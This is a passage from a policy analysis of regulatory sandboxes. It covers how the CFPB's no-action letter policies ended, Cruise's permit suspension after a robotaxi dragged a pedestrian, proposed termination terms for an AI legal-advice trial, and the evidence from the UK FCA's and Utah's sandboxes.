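The Bureau has changed its policy on these letters several times. Brookings describes the 2016 policy as narrow, with letters that staff could change at their discretion. Under the 2019 policy, companies could reasonably rely on the Bureau's commitments, and the Bureau expected terminations to be "quite rare".

The Bureau let that policy lapse on 30 September 2022. It had concluded that the policy did not encourage innovation that helped consumers and was not transparent enough, according to ICBA's *CFPB ending no action letter sandbox policies* (2022), a notice from a bankers' association that had supported the policy. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, counted letters for only four products and services under the policy.

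In January 2025 the Bureau published a new policy, along with a similar one for its sandbox, meant to correct what had gone wrong with Upstart. The Bureau would invite an applicant's competitors to apply too, and companies could not advertise their approval. The advertising ban was also a response to evidence that Payactiv, a company that offers advances on wages, was using a sandbox approval to suggest an official endorsement.

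Four months later, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew both policies along with dozens of other documents. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists them. In its withdrawal notice (CFPB, 2025), the Bureau objected to agency guidance in general, partly because guidance can impose burdens on companies without a formal rule. That reason fits these two policies poorly, since their purpose was to relieve companies of legal risk.

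The notice described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but the Bureau does not appear to have restored either policy. A company that wants a letter today therefore has no published procedure to follow. Participants should insist that their own letter or contract include the important promises, because a general policy may be withdrawn before the trial ends.

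### Cruise's driverless permits

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

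The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued its permits. The department later said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. It learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the company had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers also found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meeting, and that those who attended had relied on the video to show it instead of describing it themselves.

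The department suspended Cruise's two driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Its stated grounds included that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and the department told it how to apply to get the permits back.

This suspension was much better than the CFTC's withdrawal. It was also easier, because robotaxi passengers could take another taxi, while PredictIt traders had money tied up in contracts.

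The suspension was still slow. Cruise's cars kept driving without anyone inside for three weeks after the crash, including 11 days after the department had the full video. The software might have made a car drag someone else during that time. If Cruise had described the whole crash on the first day, the department could have ordered an immediate pause until Cruise had fixed the pull-over manoeuvre.

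Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension. It recalled 950 cars for a software change, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million for submitting incomplete crash reports to the federal road-safety regulator, and another $500,000 after admitting that it had filed a false report. Cruise had still not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition.

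General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so $2 million in penalties was trivial. Losing the permits and the trust of regulators hurt far more. The threat of such losses gives a company a strong reason to report honestly, but it may also make a regulator hesitate to suspend anyone, so it helps to have a milder option. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise had done so.

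### What to write in at the start

The regulator and the participant should agree on how the exemption will end before the first user joins, when neither has much to lose. The CFPB's January 2025 sandbox policy is a useful model, even though the Bureau has withdrawn it. It named three grounds for termination: a failure to comply in good faith, a product that did not perform as the company predicted, and a change in the law. For the second ground, the predictions should be numerical, or the two sides will argue about what the company predicted.

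For the AI legal-advice trial with 1,530 tenants, the terms might look like this:

| What happens | What the regulator does | What happens to the tenants |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly report is late | Sends a written notice and allows 14 days to correct it | The service continues |
| The company exceeds its cap | Stops new sign-ups | Existing users keep the service |
| Tenants lose their homes more often than an agreed limit | Bars the AI from taking new cases | Human lawyers take over the open cases |
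| The system gives dangerous advice, or the company hides an incident | Orders the AI to stop the same day | Lawyers first call everyone with a hearing that week |

The participant should have to report any serious incident within a day, describe the whole event in writing, and hand over the complete logs and recordings. It must also disclose facts that the regulator has not asked about. Concealment alone should be grounds for suspension, because the regulator cannot supervise the trial without reports it can trust. Early reports will contain mistakes, so a participant should not be punished for an honest mistake that it promptly corrects.

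An emergency stop needs a named official who can order it and a company that has practised carrying it out. US law already lets an agency skip the usual warning and chance to comply if the breach was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Since the official may be wrong, the stop should lapse after about two weeks unless the regulator confirms it in writing. Two weeks is long enough to check a crash video but perhaps not to investigate a complicated model, so the regulator should be able to extend the stop by giving new reasons.

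Except in an emergency, the regulator should state in writing which term the participant broke, what the evidence is, and why a smaller remedy would not work. It should publish the decision, leaving out trade secrets. The participant should get a chance to reply and, if the breach is fixable, to fix it. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal. These steps take staff time, but much less than a lawsuit would.

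The CFPB's policy allowed up to six months to wind down a product, unless it was injuring consumers. The period should instead depend on what the participant has promised its users. A robotaxi service can close in a day, but the roughly six months PredictIt had was far too short for a contract on the 2024 election. Under this approach, PredictIt would have had to stop accepting new customers and opening new contracts in August 2022, but existing contracts could have continued until the events they covered. An operator the staff no longer trusted would then have held traders' money for another two years, so an independent administrator might have had to take over the accounts.

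The company also needs money for the wind-down, and it may have no income once it loses its exemption. If up to 300 of the 1,530 tenants have open cases at any time, and a lawyer charges $600 to take over each one, the company should set aside $180,000 before it starts. A small start-up that finds this hard could begin with fewer tenants and a smaller reserve. Without the reserve, the regulator might have to let a faulty system keep running or leave up to 300 people without help before their eviction hearings.

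## Judging whether a sandbox has worked

People judge sandboxes by at least five results: how much money the firms raised, how many products they launched, how many users were harmed, what the regulator learned, and which rules changed. A sandbox can succeed by some of these measures and fail by others. For example, if a trial shows that a product is dangerous, the regulator has learned something valuable, even though the firm launches nothing and its investors lose money.

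The most careful studies measure investment, mainly because commercial databases record investment deals and no similar database records customers who received bad advice. Launches are also easy to count, but they are weak evidence that a sandbox has worked. The FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in its first cohort were moving towards a wider launch. It had selected firms that were ready to test, so many of them might have launched anyway, and a regulator that never stopped a bad product would do just as well on this measure.

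### Money raised in the UK sandbox

Between November 2016 and April 2019, the FCA admitted 118 of 375 applicants to its sandbox, in five cohorts. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied 56 of the admitted firms, comparing those that had already entered with those that would enter later. If the first cohort starts raising more money after entry while the third cohort, still waiting, does not, the sandbox may be the reason.

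Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size of $4.7 million. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. Comparing 54 sandbox firms with 158 matched firms that never entered gave almost the same estimate of the rise in capital. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the matched firms.

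The rise in total capital is more certain than its estimated size of 15%. Taken literally, a 15% rise in capital and a 50% rise in the chance of a deal would mean that the average deal shrank by almost a quarter. But firms raised nothing in 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report that their results held up under methods designed to handle the zeros, which supports the direction of the effect.

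Selection could also explain some of the rise. The FCA picked firms with an innovative product and a developed testing plan, and investors like such firms too. A firm may apply just when it is ready to seek money, or put off a funding round until the FCA has accepted it. Comparing early and late entrants removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, but not the effect of this timing. The matched firms had similar ages, locations and industries, but the researchers could not match them on product quality. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so the researchers also could not compare firms that barely got in with those that barely missed out.

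Funding rose most in the first two to four quarters after entry. Cornelli and colleagues take this as a sign that investors were responding to the sandbox itself, because investors gradually learning about a firm would have increased their funding more slowly. But the same pattern would appear if firms had timed their entry to match a funding round. The gains were larger for small and young firms, and came especially from foreign and first-time investors. This is better evidence that the sandbox had an effect, because these investors know least about a firm and gain most from knowing that a regulator has examined it.

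The sandbox probably helped firms raise money. It may have done this partly by drawing investment away from equally good firms outside it, though *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits to others. Neither result shows that customers were safe. Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to measure the effect on consumers, and a firm can survive for years by selling something that is bad for its customers.

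### What a sandbox costs

A sandbox also has to be worth its cost, which few regulators publish. In early 2019, the World Bank and CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, surveyed 62 financial regulators and received 31 responses from 28 countries (*Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey*, 2019). Running a sandbox may cost over $1 million, according to CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* (2019). In the same article, CGAP thought sandboxes had become important for monitoring markets and making small changes, but that it was not clear whether they drove bigger ones.

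The World Bank has since tried to make evaluation more systematic. Its multi-country review, *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022), offers regulators sample indicators for measuring how a sandbox operates. These indicators help regulators manage a programme, but a sandbox that processes applications quickly can still fail to detect harm from its products.

Utah's sandbox for legal services, which is separate from the state's AI sandbox, has published more detail. In March 2023 it cost about $384,000 a year to run, and the Utah Supreme Court, which oversees it, expected about $25,000 in participant fees. Participants provided some 35,000 services over the following year, so supervision cost about $11 per service, which is reasonable when clients were paying an average of $162.

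The programme was short of staff, though. For most of its life it had two full-time employees and a committee of volunteers, who reviewed applications and advised the court on which to accept. By January 2024 the court had approved 51 firms and organisations. An August 2026 draft report in Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) concluded that two people were not enough and that the office had lacked technical experts. The state's AI office has five staff, at least one with machine learning expertise, but it too has asked for help evaluating proposals.

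### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

The evidence closest to safety comes from this legal sandbox, which opened in August 2020. It lets participants break two kinds of rule: the ban on practising law without a licence, and the ban on non-lawyers owning law firms. The office sorts participants by how much lawyers are involved:

| Level | Who provides the service | Approved by January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
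| Low innovation | Licensed lawyers or paralegals, in a firm that non-lawyers partly or wholly own | 37 |
| Moderate innovation | Trained non-lawyers or software, with a lawyer regularly involved | 14 |
| High innovation | Non-lawyers or software, without a lawyer regularly involved | 0 |

The office looks for harm in three ways. Participants report what each client wanted, received, paid and achieved. Clients can complain through a link that every participant must display. Lawyers audit case files from participants that use software or non-lawyers. Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists the harms that count: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary service.

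Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, report 14 complaints from 76,216 services by January 2024. Nine of the complaints were harm-related, or one for every 8,468 services.

The total of 14 complaints is probably out of date. The evaluation also gives a rate of one complaint per 4,011 services, which would require 19 complaints. The court had already counted 14 in March 2023, so the evaluation may have combined an old total with a newer rate. Its claim that fewer than 0.01% of services led to a complaint is also wrong, since the nine harm-related complaints alone come to 0.012%. These errors are small, and the complaint rate is very low on any of the figures.

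But a low complaint rate does not establish a low harm rate. A tenant who never learns that she had a defence against eviction cannot complain that nobody told her about it. If only one harmed client in 100 complained, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or one for every 85 services. The complaint rate also looks lower when measured per service than per client. By March 2023 the sandbox had served 24,000 clients, and there had been one complaint for every 1,700 clients, or one for every 2,900 services.

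Most of the services were also not very experimental. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved provided about 79% of them. Non-lawyers and other software provided about 14,000. If all nine harm-related complaints had been about those 14,000 services, the rate would have been one complaint per 1,550 or so services, more than five times the published rate. The evaluation does not break down complaints by type of provider, so people outside the programme cannot calculate the actual rate.

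The audits looked for harm directly and found none that was material or substantial, but the office had completed only three by January 2024. If three of the 14 moderate-innovation participants had been giving poor advice, auditing three at random would have missed all of them 45% of the time. In September 2024 the court sent the office a letter telling it to restart audits, which it called the most valuable source of information on consumer harm.

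Nobody knows how these figures compare with ordinary legal services. A study reported in LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) found that approved firms in Utah and Arizona did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers. But Cornett and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on traditional lawyers. Clients of a sandbox firm also see a complaint link on its website, while clients of an ordinary lawyer have to find out where to complain, so complaint rates could differ even if the advice was equally good.

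Utah's sandbox produced no evidence on its riskiest category, providers without regular lawyer involvement. The court approved one, but it never launched and later withdrew. LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) likewise reported that no participant was using highly innovative software without a lawyer's oversight. A regulator considering an AI adviser for tenants facing eviction would therefore learn almost nothing about the adviser's safety from the sandbox's 76,216 services.

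### Why the court narrowed the programme

The Utah Supreme Court tightened its sandbox twice. In March 2023, it called the results promising but admitted that it had "very little data" on whether clients were benefiting. Some lawyers and others had told the court that waiting for complaints was too passive. The court therefore required participants to send every client a short survey, and required new applicants to show that they would reach people the legal market was failing to serve.

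The survey was an improvement, but its wording was poor. It asked clients how likely they were to recommend the service, and it also asked, "How did you benefit from using this legal service?" The second question assumes there was a benefit. A neutral question, such as "What happened in your case?", would have been more useful.

By September 2024, about three-quarters of the participants were law firms whose only novelty was non-lawyer ownership. The court found that some were taking a disproportionate share of the office's time. Many had wrongly assumed that they could use lawyers without a Utah licence, and a sizeable group had no meaningful presence in the state's legal market. Some appeared to be using their approval to suggest that the court endorsed them. The variety of participants also made the data hard to analyse. The court ordered participants that did not serve underserved people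 in Utah to leave, and expected this to remove most participants.

The court also stopped admitting companies that mainly sold immigration services for profit, because they posed an "outsized risk of consumer harm". Yet immigration had been the second most common type of service since August 2023, and the published complaint rate had stayed low. The committee that recommended the ban evidently knew of risks that the complaint rate did not reflect.

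The sandbox is authorised until August 2027, according to Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*, and the court is considering permanent rules. The working group on AI has proposed letting software give legal help without a licence if it carries certain disclaimers. But the group acknowledges in its draft that the sandbox offered only limited insight into this technology. Makers of capable AI released it directly to the public without asking Utah for permission, and the group relied more on what had happened elsewhere. If the court adopts the proposal, AI advisers could operate in Utah without the reports and audits that the sandbox required.

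The other main question was whether to let non-lawyers own law firms. An interim report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) found that no firm with this kind of ownership had shown a measurable effect on access to justice. The court's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the working group on ownership agreed in April that the evidence of a direct effect was insufficient. This result is useful, though it disappointed supporters of the reform. The programme collected too little data on client outcomes to prove that ownership makes no difference.

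### What AI sandboxes have published

Reports from AI sandboxes have so far covered methods more than results for users. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened its AI Airlock in 2024 to study medical AI that is hard to assess under existing rules. The pilot covered only a handful of products and examined questions such as how to detect findings a model has made up, how much a system should explain to doctors, and how to monitor a product after it goes on sale. The MHRA published reports on the pilot in 2025 and then admitted a second group of products.

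This counts as knowledge the regulator gained, and other regulators can reuse it. But the pilot was designed to work out what evidence a company should provide, not to measure whether patients did better. The MHRA does not appear to have published any rates of patient harm or benefit from the Airlock.

The FCA announced the first firms in its AI Live Testing programme in December 2025, including the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The programme helps firms check that their AI works safely once they are ready to use it with real customers. It could eventually produce the evidence that the older sandbox lacks, because a bank can record how many customers received wrong answers or lost money. The FCA does not appear to have published such figures yet. Some will take years to collect, since bad advice about a pension may do no visible harm until the customer retires.

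The most tangible product of the European Union's sandboxes so far is a set of guides to complying with the AI Act, which Spain's AI agency published in December 2025, drawing on its sandbox. The guides may save companies time, but they don't show whether the 12 systems in the sandbox were safe. Most other member states had no AI Act sandbox running by mid-2026, so they had no results to report. Even once more sandboxes are running, outsiders may see only some of the results, because the Act allows a project's exit report to be published only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company whose system failed has reason to refuse. Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries covering incidents and lessons, which could fill part of the gap.

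Norway, which is outside the EU, provides an example of a useful exit report. Its data protection authority ran a sandbox project on a model that the national welfare agency wanted to use to predict how long people would be on sick leave. The report concluded that the agency probably had a legal basis for using such a model, but that its right to train one on past claimants' records was much less clear. This identified a gap in the law that legislators could fix, although it didn't help the agency launch its product.

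Utah's AI office has the clearest plan for turning trials into rules. Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today to help lawmakers write*, says the office lets companies test AI under customised oversight while officials study what rules the state needs. The office has also published some results, but Doctronic's 91% agreement rate measures doctors' views of the AI's recommendations, not patient outcomes.

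### Riskwashing and closeness to firms

Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska, who study the politics of finance, have criticised sandboxes for what they call "riskwashing". A firm that has been through a regulator's sandbox looks safer, even if nobody has shown that its product is safer. Customers may then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

Utah provides direct evidence that admission to a sandbox can look like an official endorsement. Participants in its legal sandbox had to display an official badge meant to inform clients. By September 2024 the court was worried that firms were misusing the badge or that people took it as an endorsement, and some firms seemed to be using their approval to get access to restricted advertising. Upstart's no-action letter gave outside observers a similar impression. The FCA's apparent approval may also partly explain the extra investment in British sandbox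 firms.

Some of this trust is arguably deserved, because the FCA examines the firms it admits. Investors are right to take that into account, since they mostly want to know whether a firm can get a licence and stay in business. The examination gives customers less reason for trust, because they want to know whether the product works, which is still being tested.

Regulators can also limit the false impression. Utah's court replaced the website badge with a notice inviting complaints and feedback, which now helps the office find harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's short-lived 2025 policy banned companies from advertising their approval at all. A complete ban goes too far if it stops users from learning they are in an experiment. A better rule would require the notice but bar firms from using the regulator's name anywhere else.

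Critics also worry that regulators grow too close to participants. FCA case officers help firms design their tests and prepare their applications for full authorisation. After six months of this, an officer may find it hard to call the product a failure. The regulator may also want its own programme to look successful, especially if ministers have promoted it.

Supporters reply that a regulator cannot understand a new product from a distance. CFTC staff kept their distance from PredictIt for long periods and still ended up in a bitter dispute with it. Working closely with firms doesn't always make a regulator lenient either, since Utah's court decided to remove most of its sandbox's participants. Pressure can also come from competitors. In 2023 the court moved the sandbox's administration into the Utah State Bar, and it narrowed admission partly in response to the Bar's criticisms. Those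 criticisms may have been right, but the Bar's members compete with the firms in the sandbox and stood to gain from a smaller one.

The best remedy is to let case officers work closely with firms but have someone else judge the results. Even then, the evaluator may be only partly independent. Cornett and colleagues' evaluation comes from IAALS, a University of Denver research institute that developed the model Utah largely followed in building its sandbox. The institute was frank about the missing data, but a reviewer with no stake in the model might have been less willing to describe the complaint record as evidence of quality.

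### A scorecard for an outside reviewer

The questions below can be applied to any sandbox. The answers are for Utah's legal sandbox, which has published enough to be judged.

| Question | Evidence from Utah | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did it test the use that most needed testing? | The only provider without regular lawyer involvement never launched | No |
| Would it have noticed serious harm? | It had reports, a complaint link and three audits, but no published follow-up of a random sample of clients | Partly |
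| Is there a fair comparison? | Nobody collects equivalent data on ordinary lawyers | No |
| Does anyone know whether users benefited? | Prices and client numbers are known, but there is little on results | Partly |
| Did the regulator act on what it learned? | The court changed the admission rules in 2023 and 2024 | Yes |
| Did the trial inform permanent rules? | It informed the debate on ownership, but added little on AI | Partly |
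| Can outsiders check the findings? | The office published monthly reports until January 2024, then removed the archive in early 2025 | Partly |
| Was the evaluator independent? | The evaluator had developed the underlying model | Partly |
| Did it have enough staff and money? | It had two full-time staff, and fees covered a small part of its costs | No |
| Did it prevent false claims of endorsement? | The court retired the badge after four years | Partly |

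A reviewer should not add these answers into a total, because good answers elsewhere cannot make up for a sandbox that never tested the risky use or could not have detected the harm. The list leaves out money raised and products launched because they do not show whether an exemption was safe. A government that wants to support start-ups can measure them separately.

The regulator should publish the questions before the first user joins, so that participants collect the right data. Utah can still improve some of its answers before August 2027 by having independent lawyers review 300 randomly chosen files from services that non-lawyers or software provided. If they found no serious harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of serious harm at about 1%. That is a much weaker claim than one complaint in 8,468 services, but it would be about harm rather than complaints.
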